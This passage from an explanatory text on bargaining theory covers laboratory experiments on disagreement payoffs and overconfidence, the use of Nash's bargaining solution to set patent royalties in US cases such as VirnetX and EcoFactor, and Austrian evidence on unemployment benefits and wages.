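Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, manipulated subjects' confidence in an experiment at the University of Lausanne. About half of the 190 subjects took an easy general-knowledge quiz, and the rest took a hard one. People tend to overrate their rank after an easy test, because they forget that it was easy for everyone, and to underrate it after a hard one. The subjects followed this pattern. In groups of about 24, those who took the easy quiz placed themselves two ranks too high on average.

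The experimenters then paired the subjects at random. A pair with good combined ranks had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and a pair with poor ones had 20. Both members of a pair learned which of them had done better, but not by how much. They had ten minutes to exchange proposals anonymously by computer, and got nothing if they failed to agree.

| | 20 francs to divide | 39 francs to divide |
|---|---|---|
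| Easy quiz | 28% of 25 pairs failed | 0% of 22 pairs failed |
| Hard quiz | 5% of 20 pairs failed | 3.6% of 28 pairs failed |

The 28 per cent is seven pairs, and the overall difference between the quizzes, 15 per cent against 4, is only weakly significant. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the subjects who took the easy quiz and had 39 francs to divide were also overconfident and always agreed. Colzani and Santos-Pinto point to a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people value a high opinion of themselves. A small total suggests that someone in the pair did badly, and accepting the smaller share means admitting to being that person. Some people may care more about avoiding that than about their part of 20 francs.

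Participants in this experiment overestimated their own contributions, not their alternatives, since everyone knew that disagreement was worth zero. The result therefore shows that mistaken beliefs about what one is owed can prevent a deal even when both sides know the disagreement point. It is only indirect evidence about people who misjudge their alternatives.

### When a party cannot judge the offer

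A party may know its disagreement payoff exactly and still be unable to tell whether an offer beats it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who picks one policy from several that only the proposer can see. In the main example, keeping the status quo is worth 0 to each side. A policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, so every policy produces a total gain of 2. The value of x is random, with an average of 1, and 86 per cent of policies benefit both sides.

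If the responder can never evaluate a proposal, the proposer picks the policy with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1.83 and the responder should accept, but with four it averages 2.08 and the responder should refuse.

Suppose there are eight policies and the responder can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time. If the responder always accepted proposals it couldn't evaluate, the proposer could exploit it. But if it never accepted them, the proposer would have no reason to offer anything harmful, and accepting blindly would then be safe. In equilibrium, a responder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it about 17 per cent of the time. The proposer puts forward a mutually beneficial policy for 84 per cent of the possible sets of policies, yet the responder accepts only 34 per cent of proposals overall.

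Both sides would do better if the proposer let a random draw make the choice. The proposer's expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03. Ali and colleagues also find that both can gain when the responder can more often evaluate proposals, mainly because more proposals then pass. A negotiator with a complicated but fair offer may therefore benefit from paying for the other side's expert.

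### Working with ranges

An analyst who doesn't know a disagreement payoff learns more from a range than from a single best guess. The analyst can write down the lowest and highest plausible figures for each party, then compare the sum of the low figures and the sum of the high figures with the total available from a deal. Suppose the total is 200, firm 1's disagreement payoff is between 50 and 90, and firm 2's is between 30 and 80. The low figures sum to 80 and the high figures to 170, both less than 200, so a deal can make both firms better off anywhere in these ranges.

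- The two low figures add up to 80. If they had come to more than 200, no deal would be possible and the talks would be pointless.
- The two high figures add up to 170. Since this is below 200, a deal is possible whatever the truth is, and any split that gives firm 1 between 90 and 120 is acceptable to both.

If firm 2's highest possible disagreement payoff were 120, the two firms' highest payoffs would add up to 210, and no single split would be sure to give each firm at least its disagreement payoff. This is the kind of situation the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers, where some worthwhile deals are likely to fail.

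The split is most lopsided when one firm's disagreement payoff is at its lowest and the other's is at its highest. With equal weights, firm 1 gets the least, 85, when its disagreement payoff is 50 and firm 2's is 80. It gets the most, 130, when its disagreement payoff is 90 and firm 2's is 30. An analyst who reports 110 as the answer should also report this range.

Even a vague, unproven claim about an alternative has an effect. According to the University of Delaware, research by John Sawyer and Dustin Sleesman found that negotiators who only might receive another offer felt more powerful and did better than those with no alternative. Their opponents also saw them as more powerful when they mentioned the possible offer. When the other side announces a figure, a party should therefore revise its estimate of that side's disagreement payoff only as far as the evidence supports. A signed offer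 may narrow the range to a single number, while talk of other interested parties is weak evidence from someone who has had weeks to accept their offers and is still negotiating.

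## A full calculation: setting a patent royalty

In US patent cases, experts use Nash's formula to estimate the terms of a deal that never took place. A firm that infringes a patent owes the patent holder at least a reasonable royalty. To set that royalty, courts usually ask what the two sides would have agreed to in a *hypothetical negotiation* over a licence just before the infringement began.

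In a 1970 case between Georgia-Pacific and U.S. Plywood, a federal court in New York listed fifteen factors for setting a patent royalty. The first is what others have paid to license the same patent. The fifteenth is the amount a willing licensor and a willing licensee would have agreed on in a hypothetical negotiation. Kryskowski and Kryskowski treat the fifteenth factor as a reason to use Nash's solution, and suggest using the other fourteen to estimate its inputs.

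Courts assume that both sides in this negotiation know the patent is valid and covers the product, but real negotiators are rarely so sure. Suppose a licence would cost $11 million if the patent were certainly valid, but the holder has only a 60 per cent chance of winning that sum at trial, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The holder expects to gain $5.6 million from a trial and the other firm expects to lose $7.6 million. If they split the $2 million saved by avoiding trial equally, they settle at $6.6 million. Royalties that firms agree to under such doubt may therefore be lower than the one a court is trying to estimate.

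Courts also assume that the talks succeed. In bargaining theory, talks can fail because both sides may do better without a licence. A patent holder in that position may prefer to claim the profits it lost through the infringement, the main alternative to a royalty.

### From the accounts to a rate

Suppose a manufacturer expects $100 million in revenue and $80 million in operating costs from a product that uses the patent. Kryskowski and Kryskowski take the operating income as the total, so V is $20 million. The operating margin m, which is operating income divided by revenue, is 20 per cent.

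The licensor is party 1, and its disagreement payoff is what it could earn from the next-best use of the patent, say $6 million from an exclusive licence to a second manufacturer. The first manufacturer is party 2, and its disagreement payoff is what it could earn from its next-best design, say $4 million from a version without the patented feature. Dividing each payoff by the $20 million total gives q1 = 0.3 and q2 = 0.2.

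The calculation depends on the second manufacturer wanting an exclusive licence. If the licensor could license both firms, it would collect the $6 million with or without this deal, so granting this licence would cost it nothing. Its disagreement payoff would then be zero, unless the analyst also added the $6 million to the total.

If the royalty is a fraction r of revenue, the licensor's share of the operating income is r/m. Putting this into the general formula for the split gives

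r/m = q1 + α(1 − q1 − q2).

With equal weights, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, so r is 0.55 × 20 = 11 per cent. The licensor gets $11 million and the manufacturer keeps $9 million, each $5 million more than it would get without a deal. The licensor would accept any rate down to mq1, or 6 per cent, and the manufacturer would pay up to m(1 − q2), or 16 per cent.

Because the royalty is a percentage of revenue, it does not fall when costs rise. If the product cost $90 million to make and sell, the manufacturer would have $10 million in operating income before the royalty and would owe $11 million. The calculation must therefore use the margin the parties would have expected at the time.

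Kryskowski and Kryskowski use the parties' next-best alternatives as disagreement payoffs. If nothing forced the talks to end, these alternatives would be outside options, which only set the least each side would accept. Two equally patient parties who earned nothing from the patent during such talks would split the $20 million equally, at a rate of 10 per cent, because each would prefer $10 million to its alternative. The 11 per cent rate is more plausible if the talks could collapse. The timing of the hypothetical negotiation gives some support to this, since a manufacturer about to start production may soon have to commit to one design. An expert would need to show that from the manufacturer's actual schedule.

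### Choosing the bargaining weight

Kryskowski and Kryskowski offer three ways of deriving α from the disagreement payoffs, which they say requires the least information.

In the first, each side's strength equals its normalised disagreement payoff, so α = 1/2 + (q1 − q2)/2. Here α is 0.55 and the royalty is 11.5 per cent. In the second, α = q1/(q1 + q2), which is 0.6, and the royalty is 12 per cent. The second gives the same result as dividing the whole operating income in proportion to the disagreement payoffs.

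The third is meant to make the licensee's strength depend on the licensor's weakness, but the paper is inconsistent about it. The weight in its table gives a royalty of 11.67 per cent, while its royalty equation gives 11.33 per cent. The equation corresponds to a different weight, (1 − q2)/(2 − q1 − q2), which makes each side's strength depend on the other's weakness.

All three weightings count the same advantage twice. The formula already includes the disagreement payoffs, q1 and q2, because a party can walk away and still receive them. Kryskowski and Kryskowski give the same reason for treating these payoffs as a measure of bargaining strength. Near (0.3, 0.2), a small rise in q1 raises the licensor's share of the income by the following fractions of that rise.

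| Weighting | Effect with α held fixed | Extra effect through α | Whole effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| α = 1/2 + (q1 − q2)/2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| α = q1/(q1 + q2) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The extra effect could be justified if a good alternative also made a party more patient, for instance because income from elsewhere let it wait longer for a deal, but then the expert should measure patience directly. In the game of alternating offers, a party's weight depends on both parties' discount rates. If the licensor discounts the future at 15 per cent a year and the manufacturer at 10 per cent, α is 10/25 = 0.4 and the formula gives a royalty of 10 per cent. The licensor has the lower weight despite its better alternative. Kryskowski and Kryskowski call their second weighting equivalent to a limiting case of this game, but the two match only if q1/q2 equals the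 manufacturer's discount rate divided by the licensor's, which need not be true.

The paper also gives a method that does not rely on disagreement payoffs. Each party rates its own strength and the other's between 0 and 1, so each receives two ratings. The weight is one half plus a quarter of the difference between the licensor's total and the licensee's. The ratings can draw on the number of competing licensors, the market share the patent would bring, or the life left in the patent.

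Suppose two licensors offer suitable technology to eight potential licensees. The paper's formula then gives the licensor a strength of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The manufacturer wants 40 percentage points of market share and the patent would bring it 10, which gives the licensor a strength of 10/40 = 0.25. The licensor averages the two figures and rates itself at 0.5. The manufacturer considers only the patent's remaining life, 15 years out of 20, and rates the licensor at 0.75. If the manufacturer rates itself at 2/3 and the licensor rates the manufacturer at 1/2, α is 0.52 and the royalty is 11.2 per cent.

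Kryskowski and Kryskowski admit that such ratings can be "somewhat arbitrary" and offer their example only as an illustration. The competition formula has a more basic flaw. With one licensor and one possible licensee, it gives the licensor a strength of zero, although neither side has anyone else to deal with. The number of potential licensees may also have affected q1 already, so this method, too, can count an advantage twice. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate. If the licensor raised its self-rating from 0.5 to 0.9, the royalty would rise by one percentage point, or $1 million.

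A past licence between similar firms is better evidence. Solving the royalty formula for the weight gives

α = (r/m − q1)/(1 − q1 − q2).

If a comparable deal had the same margin and disagreement payoffs but a royalty of 9 per cent, α was (0.45 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.3. Errors in these figures would change the estimate. If q1 in that deal was actually 0.25 rather than 0.3, α was 0.36.

### How errors carry through

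The next table keeps the margin at 20 per cent and changes the disagreement payoffs. The last two columns use the paper's first and second weightings.

| (q1, q2) | Acceptable rates | Equal weights | α = 1/2 + (q1 − q2)/2 | α = q1/(q1 + q2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2) | 6% to 16% | 11% | 11.5% | 12% |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 8% to 16% | 12% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 6% to 14% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
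| (0.4, 0.3) | 8% to 14% | 11% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 8% to 18% | 13% | 14.5% | 16% |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 4% to 14% | 9% | 8.5% | 8% |
| (0, 0.2) | 0% to 16% | 8% | 6.4% | 0% |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 6% only | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| (0.3, 0.75) | None | No licence | No licence | No licence |

With equal weights, an error of 0.1 in either disagreement payoff moves the royalty by one percentage point. The errors cancel if the expert overestimates both payoffs by 0.1, but they add up if one estimate is too high and the other too low, so the royalty could be anywhere from 9 to 13 per cent. Under the proportional weighting, the range is 8 to 16 per cent, twice as wide.

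No royalty is acceptable to both sides if q1 and q2 add up to more than one. When q1 is 0.3, a deal is therefore possible only if q2 is at most 0.7. If q2 is 0.75, the licensor still needs at least 6 per cent, but the manufacturer will pay at most 5 per cent.

Normalising can hide the effect of a mistaken margin. Suppose the product's operating income is only $8 million, while the alternatives are still worth $6 million and $4 million. Together the alternatives are worth more than that income, so there should be no licence. But an expert who lowers the margin to 8 per cent and leaves q1 and q2 at 0.3 and 0.2 will recommend a royalty of 4.4 per cent, or $4.4 million, which is less than the $6 million the licensor could get from the second manufacturer. The expert has to recalculate q1 and q2 from the dollar amounts whenever the income estimate changes.

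Kryskowski and Kryskowski propose a check on any choice of weight: the royalty should rise when q1 rises and fall when q2 rises. They say that this maintains "Pareto efficiency", but their conditions concern monotonicity, meaning that a better alternative leads to a better deal. An agreement is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Every royalty in their model is Pareto efficient, because the two sides always divide the whole operating income.

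The paper's own example of a violation shows the difference. It uses the weight

α = 1/2 + (1/4)[q1 + 1/3 − q1/(q1 + q2) − (1 − q1)].

Suppose q2 is 0.05. The royalty is 6.3 per cent if q1 is 0, but falls to 5.2 per cent if q1 rises to 0.05, because in this formula a better alternative for the licensor also makes the licensor think the manufacturer is stronger. Both royalties are efficient, since the lower one only moves money from the licensor to the manufacturer. The result is still absurd, and the check is useful because it catches it. But the check is slightly too strict, because if α is fixed at 1, which the paper allows, the licensor takes all of the gain from agreement and a rise in q1 leaves the royalty unchanged.

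### Why courts resisted the equal split

Oracle used Nash's solution in a $6 billion damages claim against Google, but Judge William Alsup refused to allow the method. According to BVR's *So far, the Nash Bargaining Solution is no stand-alone substitute* (2013), Alsup thought no jury could follow the mathematics, and described using the solution as "clothing a fifty-percent assumption in an impenetrable façade". Kryskowski and Kryskowski try to make the formula easier to follow with a chart that lets a juror lay a ruler across the inputs and read off the royalty, but the chart doesn't explain where the fifty percent comes from.

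Alsup also remarked, as quoted in JD Supra's *Intellectual Property Bulletin*, that patent owners naturally love a method that gives them half the surplus, which will usually be half of the infringer's profits. Half the surplus is about half the profits only if both disagreement payoffs are close to zero. If the licensor has no other use for the patent and the manufacturer could earn 80 per cent as much from another design, an equal split of the surplus gives the licensor a tenth of the profits. Alsup's remark is a good objection to experts who ignore the disagreement payoffs.

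Other trial judges disagreed about whether to allow Nash's solution. One allowed it as a check on a separate analysis of the Georgia-Pacific factors. Another allowed it because the expert had considered market competition and the patent holder's policy of using its own patents. Others excluded it because the experts had not connected it to the facts of the case in this way.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, took up the question in *VirnetX, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2014). A jury had awarded VirnetX $368 million against Apple over patents on secure internet communication. VirnetX's damages expert, Roy Weinstein, had helped write the 2001 royalty model that Kryskowski and Kryskowski adapt. He estimated the profits that Apple's video-calling feature, FaceTime, had added, using the front-facing camera as a proxy. He cited Nash for an equal split, then reduced VirnetX's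 share to 45 per cent because Apple had more bargaining power. This came to $588 million. A second estimate, based on a survey suggesting that 18 per cent of device sales depended on FaceTime, used the same 45 per cent and came to $606 million.

The Federal Circuit held that the jury should not have heard this. Nash proved that an equal split follows from certain premises. Anyone applying the result to a real case has to show that the premises fit it, and Weinstein had not. The court compared the equal split to the "25 per cent rule", which it had rejected in 2011. That rule gave a patent holder a quarter of a product's profits whatever the facts. Weinstein's later adjustment to the split did not help, because he barely explained why Apple's advantage was worth five percentage points. The judges also worried that jurors who had heard "50/50" would hesitate to move far from it, even if the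 evidence supported a different split.

Weinstein's calculation also left out the licensor's disagreement payoff. In the example, the patent adds $16 million to the manufacturer's profits, raising them from $4 million to $20 million. Half of that increase is $8 million, and 45 per cent is $7.2 million. Nash's solution with equal weights gives a royalty of $11 million, because the licensor gives up $6 million by signing. Splitting the added profit in half is Nash's solution only if the licensor gives up nothing. That may well have been true of VirnetX, a licensing company that could also license other firms, but an expert would have to establish it.

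The court did commend the parties for dividing only the added profits. Weinstein's other estimate had taken 1 per cent of the price of each device, for a total of $708 million, and the court rejected it because the price also covered touchscreens, processors and many other components. In theory, an analyst can count profits from the whole device, as long as the disagreement payoff includes the profits the device would earn without the patented feature. Suppose a phone earns $1,000 million with the feature and would earn $984 million without it, and the licensor's alternative is again worth $6 million. The royalty is still $11 million. But if the expert overestimates the $984 million by just 1 per cent, the royalty drops to about $6.1 million. The calculation is much less sensitive to such errors when it counts only the added profit.

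The ruling is also a problem for Kryskowski and Kryskowski, who hope their method will satisfy the courts. Their formula turns perceived strengths into a weight by starting at one half and adjusting from there, which is what the court objected to. An expert who used it would have to justify the starting point as well as every rating.

### How courts judge damages testimony now

The Federal Circuit's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) shows how closely judges now examine an expert's inputs, though the case did not involve Nash's solution. EcoFactor, which holds a patent on smart thermostats, had won $20 million. Its expert testified that three earlier licensees had agreed to a particular rate per thermostat, but all three had paid lump sums. Their contracts recorded only that EcoFactor believed the rate was reasonable, and two of the contracts stated that the payment was not based on sales.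 EcoFactor's chief executive said the lump sums were based on the rate, but had never seen the licensees' sales figures.

The court ordered a new trial on damages. Under the federal rules of evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A judge has to decide this before the jury hears the expert. Bloomberg Law's *Google Keeps Win Over $20 Million Patent Case as Justices Pass* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear EcoFactor's appeal.

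The contracts were still evidence of what EcoFactor would have accepted. But the royalty formula also depends on what the licensee could earn from another design, and a patent holder's stated rate is little evidence of that. Even a rate that both sides accepted shows only that it lay within their bargaining range, which is not enough to determine q1, q2 and α together.

Crouch (2026) describes a year of stricter rulings after EcoFactor, including one that overturned a $64 million award against Goodyear, and then a decision that limited this strictness. That decision, the Federal Circuit's *Willis Electric Co., Ltd. v. Polygroup Ltd* (2026), concerned a patent on a connector for artificial Christmas trees with built-in lights. One expert proposed a royalty of $5 a tree and the other 25 to 35 cents. The jury chose $4, about $42.5 million in all, and the court upheld the award. It reasoned that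 nobody can prove the result of an imaginary negotiation with mathematical certainty, and that jurors may choose between experts who use different reliable methods.

According to Saul Ewing's *Federal Circuit Affirms $42 Million Damages Award*, the patent holder's expert used both an analysis of profits, which gave a range of $4.30 to $20 a tree, and five existing licences, which gave $2 to $5, rather than a single formula. The $2 rate came from Willis's own licence, and the expert explained it by Willis's bargaining position. So courts do accept arguments about bargaining power. In Crouch's reading, judges should exclude an expert who relies on a fact that the evidence contradicts, but let the jury decide when reasonable people could disagree about the method.

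Experts who favour bargaining models make a similar argument. Law360's *A Guide To Understanding Fed. Circ.'s VirnetX Opinion* (2014) argues that the ruling against VirnetX did not logically rule out Nash's solution, though trial judges might demand more evidence in practice. Klenk (2018), in *Bargaining Model Takeaways From Limelight Ruling*, describes a later case in which a Virginia court excluded a model based on Rubinstein's game. The judge called such models "potentially admissible" but found that the expert had not connected this one to the facts. Sidak (2015), in *Bargaining Power and Patent Damages*, proposes defining the bargaining range first and then using the facts of the case to assess bargaining power.

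This defence is convincing for most of the formula. An expert can document the operating income from the manufacturer's forecasts, the licensor's alternative from a rival's written offer, and the manufacturer's alternative from engineers' estimates for another design. The bargaining weight is harder to support, and no court has to accept one half by default. Presenting the range before any single figure would at least avoid anchoring jurors on an equal split, and it would show them how much the weight matters. With the original figures, the royalty could be anywhere from $6 million to $16 million, depending on α. If the manufacturer's next-best design would earn $12 million instead of $4 million, the range is only $6 million to $8 million.

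## Whether real bargainers split as the formula says

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the total and both disagreement payoffs, announce them to both sides, and watch people divide real money, whereas nobody can observe the negotiation that a patent court imagines.

With equal weights, the formula predicts that a party will get 50 pence more from a deal if its own disagreement payoff rises by a pound, and 50 pence less if the other side's does. The sizes of these two changes add up to one pound whatever the weights, so experimenters can test the formula without knowing α.

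### About half the predicted response

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) ran this test in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* Subjects played forty rounds against changing opponents, dividing either £5 or £20. In each round the experimenters drew the two disagreement payoffs at random, between 5 and 45 per cent of the total, and showed them to both sides. Some pairs played Nash's demand game, in which each side makes a single final demand. Others could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

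In the demand game, the effect of a subject's own disagreement payoff was about 0.2 and the effect of the opponent's was slightly smaller, so the sum was about 0.4. With free offers, each effect was about 0.3 and the sum about 0.6. If one side has a disagreement payoff of 45 per cent of the total and the other has 5 per cent, the formula divides the total 70–30, but effects of 0.3 would move an equal split only to 62–38. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the gap, because subjects responded about half as much as predicted in both early and late rounds. Moderately higher stakes made little difference.

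Other experiments found shortfalls of different sizes. Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007), in *Is there as-if bargaining?*, had each subject submit an ambitious demand and a fallback demand, which applied if the ambitious ones were incompatible. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, calculate from those results that the two effects summed to 0.71 for ambitious demands and 0.78 for fallback demands. They also cite an experiment by Lawrence Kahn and Keith Murnighan that used 32 versions of alternating offers. Its subjects responded to changes in bargaining power 48 to 88 per cent as much as theory predicted, depending on the measure.

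### Risk aversion and concern for the other side

Risk aversion mostly changes the level of the split, because cautious bargainers settle for less. It does little to explain the puzzle, which is how far the split moves when the disagreement points change.

Suppose we move £10 from party 2's disagreement payoff to party 1's. If neither party's attitude to a gamble depends on how much money it has, they face the same problem as before, except that party 1 is £10 richer and party 2 is £10 poorer. The deal should then shift by exactly £10 in party 1's favour, so the two effects still add up to one. If people become more willing to gamble as they get richer, party 1 should gain more than £10. In the earlier example of a risk-averse party dividing 200, party 1 got about 106.7 when the disagreement point was (60, 40). At (70, 30) it would get 117.0, a rise of 10.3. With these common kinds of risk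 aversion, the two effects should therefore add up to one or more, but in the 2013 experiment they added up to about a half.

Anbarci and Feltovich had only mixed success explaining the results with a model in which subjects make random mistakes. A simple model in which subjects also care about the other side's payoff could explain the main results.

Even a mild dislike of inequality can have a large effect on the split. Suppose two people are dividing £10 and have disagreement payoffs of £4 and £2, so Nash's solution for money is £6 and £4. Suppose also that each dislikes a £1 gap between their payoffs as much as losing 6 pence, and a £2 gap as much as losing 23 pence, with or without a deal. The product of their gains is then largest at about £5.50 and £4.50, which halves the favoured person's advantage. Near £6 and £4, moving a few pence from one person to the other hardly changes the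 product of their gains in money, so even a small benefit to both from narrowing the gap can shift the solution.

### The equal split as a safe guess

An equal split can also attract people who care only about their own money. Suppose the £10 and the disagreement payoffs are the same as before, but each person makes one final demand. The first person expects the other to ask for either £4 or £5. Asking for £6 brings £6 if the other asks for £4, but only the disagreement payoff of £4 if the other asks for £5. Asking for £5 brings £5 in both cases. The first person should therefore ask for £5 if the other is more likely than not to do the same.

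This explanation suggests that people should respond more strongly when an equal split would leave one of them worse off than no deal. That was never the case in the 2013 experiment, because no disagreement payoff exceeded 45 per cent of the amount being split. It was the case for 24 per cent of pairs in an experiment Anbarci and Feltovich reported in 2017.

The 176 subjects, at the University of Aberdeen, bargained in pairs over £10 in each round. They first spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each string a subject completed added 15 pence to that subject's disagreement payoff. One member of each pair got shorter strings and so usually earned more. The pairs then either made single demands or exchanged offers for up to two minutes, without sending any other messages.

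In the demand game, 62 per cent of pairs reached agreement, compared with 80 per cent when pairs could exchange offers freely. When neither side's disagreement payoff exceeded half the total, 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent of those under free exchange were equal splits. When one side's disagreement payoff did exceed half, equal splits fell to 5 and 8 per cent of agreements, respectively.

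The table shows the sum of the two effects among pairs that agreed, along with the predictions of Nash's formula and the floor rule. Under the floor rule, the parties split equally unless one of them could get more than half without a deal.

| Largest disagreement payoff | Nash's formula | Floor rule | Single demands | Free offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half the total | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
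| More than half the total | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

In the first row, free offers removed more than half of the shortfall, which suggests that much of it comes from the difficulty of guessing what a stranger will demand. Concern for the other side may account for the rest, though Anbarci and Feltovich do not say how much each contributes.

Nash's formula and the floor rule both predict one for the last figure in the second row, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.72 to 1.02, includes one. Under the floor rule, an extra pound on the favoured party's disagreement payoff there moves a whole pound between the parties, and an extra pound on the other party's moves nothing. Averaged over both parties, as in these estimates, each effect is 0.5, as in Nash's formula. The size of the response therefore can't show which rule the subjects were closer to. The two rules differ in who gets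 the gain from agreement.

Subjects responded least to breakdown payoffs in the demand game, where every demand was final and those payoffs were therefore the right disagreement point. A wrong disagreement point can't explain the theory's failure there, though it might explain the failure with free offers, where either side could choose to end the talks.

### Taking less than the disagreement payoff

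A person who could get more than half of the total without a deal loses money by agreeing to an equal split. A few pairs in Aberdeen still agreed to split equally. Equal splits were common in experiments that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published in 1982, even though one person could typically get about 80 per cent of the total without a deal and the other little or nothing.

Those subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, so they may have wanted to avoid looking greedy. In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer reported a version in which some subjects won the favoured position in a game of skill, and some read instructions saying that using the position was acceptable. The instructions had more effect than the game. Even favoured subjects who had won the game and read those instructions got less, on average, than their disagreement payoff.

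Anonymity does not remove the behaviour completely. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo bargained by computer. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money, and could chat and make offers. The twelve situations varied in the number of eggs each hen laid, the tax on eggs, and the number of hens each side would get without a deal.

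Equal earnings were the most common result. In five of the twelve situations, they left one person with less than their disagreement payoff, and a significant fraction of participants still agreed to them. Participants rarely did so when the favoured person had to give up 62 per cent or more of that payoff. In the other situations the sacrifice was at most 44 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show where between these figures people stop accepting equal earnings.

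Participants who could see each other's earnings tended to equalise them. Nash's solution predicted these agreements poorly, partly because participants did not follow his condition that the units of payoff are irrelevant. Suppose two farmers are dividing 150 hens, neither gets any without a deal, and hens lay twice as many eggs on one farm as on the other. Nash's solution ignores the difference in eggs and gives each farmer 75 hens. Equal earnings would require 50 hens for the more productive farm and 100 for the other.

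Navarro and Veszteg compared six solutions, and the floor rule was the closest on average to the observed agreements. This is consistent with the 1989 outside-option experiment, but it doesn't prove that participants reasoned as the theory of alternating offers assumes. People who simply like equality until they lose too much by it would reach many of the same agreements.

People also sometimes give up equality for a higher total. In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), 112 subjects chose in pairs between two or three possible contracts, and neither person got anything if they disagreed. Almost all pairs chose an equal contract when it also had the highest total. When an unequal contract had a higher total, more pairs chose it, and in some situations more than half did.

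In most situations, more pairs chose the equal contract when there were two unequal ones than when there was only one, probably because having two made the equal contract look like a compromise. This contradicts Nash's independence axiom, under which removing an unchosen contract should make no difference. An older experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had seemed to support the axiom. Pairs dividing a dollar still split it equally when one person could get no more than 60 cents, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given that person 37.5 cents. But a habit of splitting equally explains the result as well as Nash's axiom.

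### Positions that people have earned

Subjects may hesitate to use an advantage they got by luck. The Aberdeen subjects earned theirs, at least in part. But when neither side could get more than half the total without a deal, they did not respond to their disagreement points consistently more than subjects in the 2013 experiment did. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differ in other ways.

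Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, had two groups perform the same task. In one group, performance determined the disagreement payoffs, and in the other, the experimenter assigned them at random. Subjects responded more to their disagreement payoffs when they had earned them. An earlier version of the study described the difference as small but statistically significant. Outside the laboratory, a good alternative is often the result of work, such as a supplier's search for other customers. Experiments with random payoffs may therefore somewhat understate how strongly people respond to their alternatives in ordinary negotiations.

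### Unemployment benefits and wages

Economists often apply Nash's formula to wages, treating the value of becoming unemployed as the worker's disagreement payoff. Higher unemployment benefits should then raise the wages of people who have jobs. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested this with four Austrian benefit reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001.

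Each reform raised benefits for workers in some salary bands but not others. The 1985 reform raised some workers' benefits by as much as 28 per cent. Jäger and colleagues compared wage growth in the two groups before and after each reform, using administrative records that go back to 1972. Austria suits the test because people who quit can claim benefits after 28 days. In the United States, people who quit are formally ineligible, so workers who threaten to quit can't count on benefits.

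The predicted response is larger than one might expect, because a worker who leaves will eventually bargain with another employer.

1. If α is the worker's bargaining weight, the wage should rise by α when the worker's output rises by $1, and by 1 − α when the value of leaving rises by $1.
2. Other studies find that wages rise by about 10 cents when a worker's output at a particular firm rises by $1. This implies that α is about 0.1, and 1 − α is 0.9.
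3. In the basic model, Austrian workers who leave a job can expect to spend 10.4 per cent of their later time on benefits and the rest in other jobs. A $1 rise in benefits therefore directly raises the current wage by 0.9 × 0.104, or about 9 cents.
4. Wages in those later jobs should rise too, which makes leaving still more attractive. If s is the full response, then s = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896s), which gives s = 0.48.

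The basic prediction is therefore a rise of 48 cents for every extra dollar of benefits. It drops to 24 cents when the model allows for time out of work without benefits.

Jäger and colleagues' main estimates of the wage response are below 1 cent per extra dollar of benefits. They can rule out a response above 3 cents in their preferred analysis and above 7 cents in all their analyses. The model also predicts that wages should respond much more among workers likely to spend a long time on benefits. When they divided workers by this likelihood, they found no wage effect in either the top or the bottom group.

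Some ordinary explanations don't fit the evidence. Wages had still not responded after two years, or among people newly hired out of unemployment, so slow adjustment by employers seems an unlikely cause. Survey evidence suggests that Austrian employees know what benefits they would receive, which counts against the idea that workers are unaware of them. Average pay in manufacturing was more than 20 per cent above the minimums set by industry-wide agreements, so firms had room to respond.

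### A low bargaining weight makes the puzzle worse

Nash's formula implies that the less bargaining power a worker has, the more closely the wage should follow what the worker would get by leaving. Low bargaining power therefore would not explain why a worker fails to benefit from a better alternative.

α would have to be about 0.77 to reduce the basic prediction from 48 cents to 3, and about 0.91 to reduce it to 1 cent. Workers with weights that high would get most of any increase in what they produce for their firm, but they actually get about a tenth. The formula can match either response alone, but not both with the same α.

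Bargainers in the laboratory also respond less to disagreement payoffs than the formula predicts, but a similar tendency would not be enough to explain the Austrian result. If wages responded only half as much to the value of leaving, the predicted effect of a $1 rise in benefits would fall to 7 or 8 cents, still more than twice the 3-cent limit. The effect would fall by more than half because wages in later jobs would also rise less, adding less to the value of leaving.

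### Delay instead of unemployment

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, argue that unemployment is the wrong disagreement point. Once an employer has found a suitable worker, both would lose by starting the search again, so their only credible threat is delay. Hall and Milgrom therefore model the talks as a game of alternating offers. Each day without a deal brings the worker a small payoff, costs the employer something, and carries a slight chance that the job disappears. The state of the job market affects the talks mainly through that chance.

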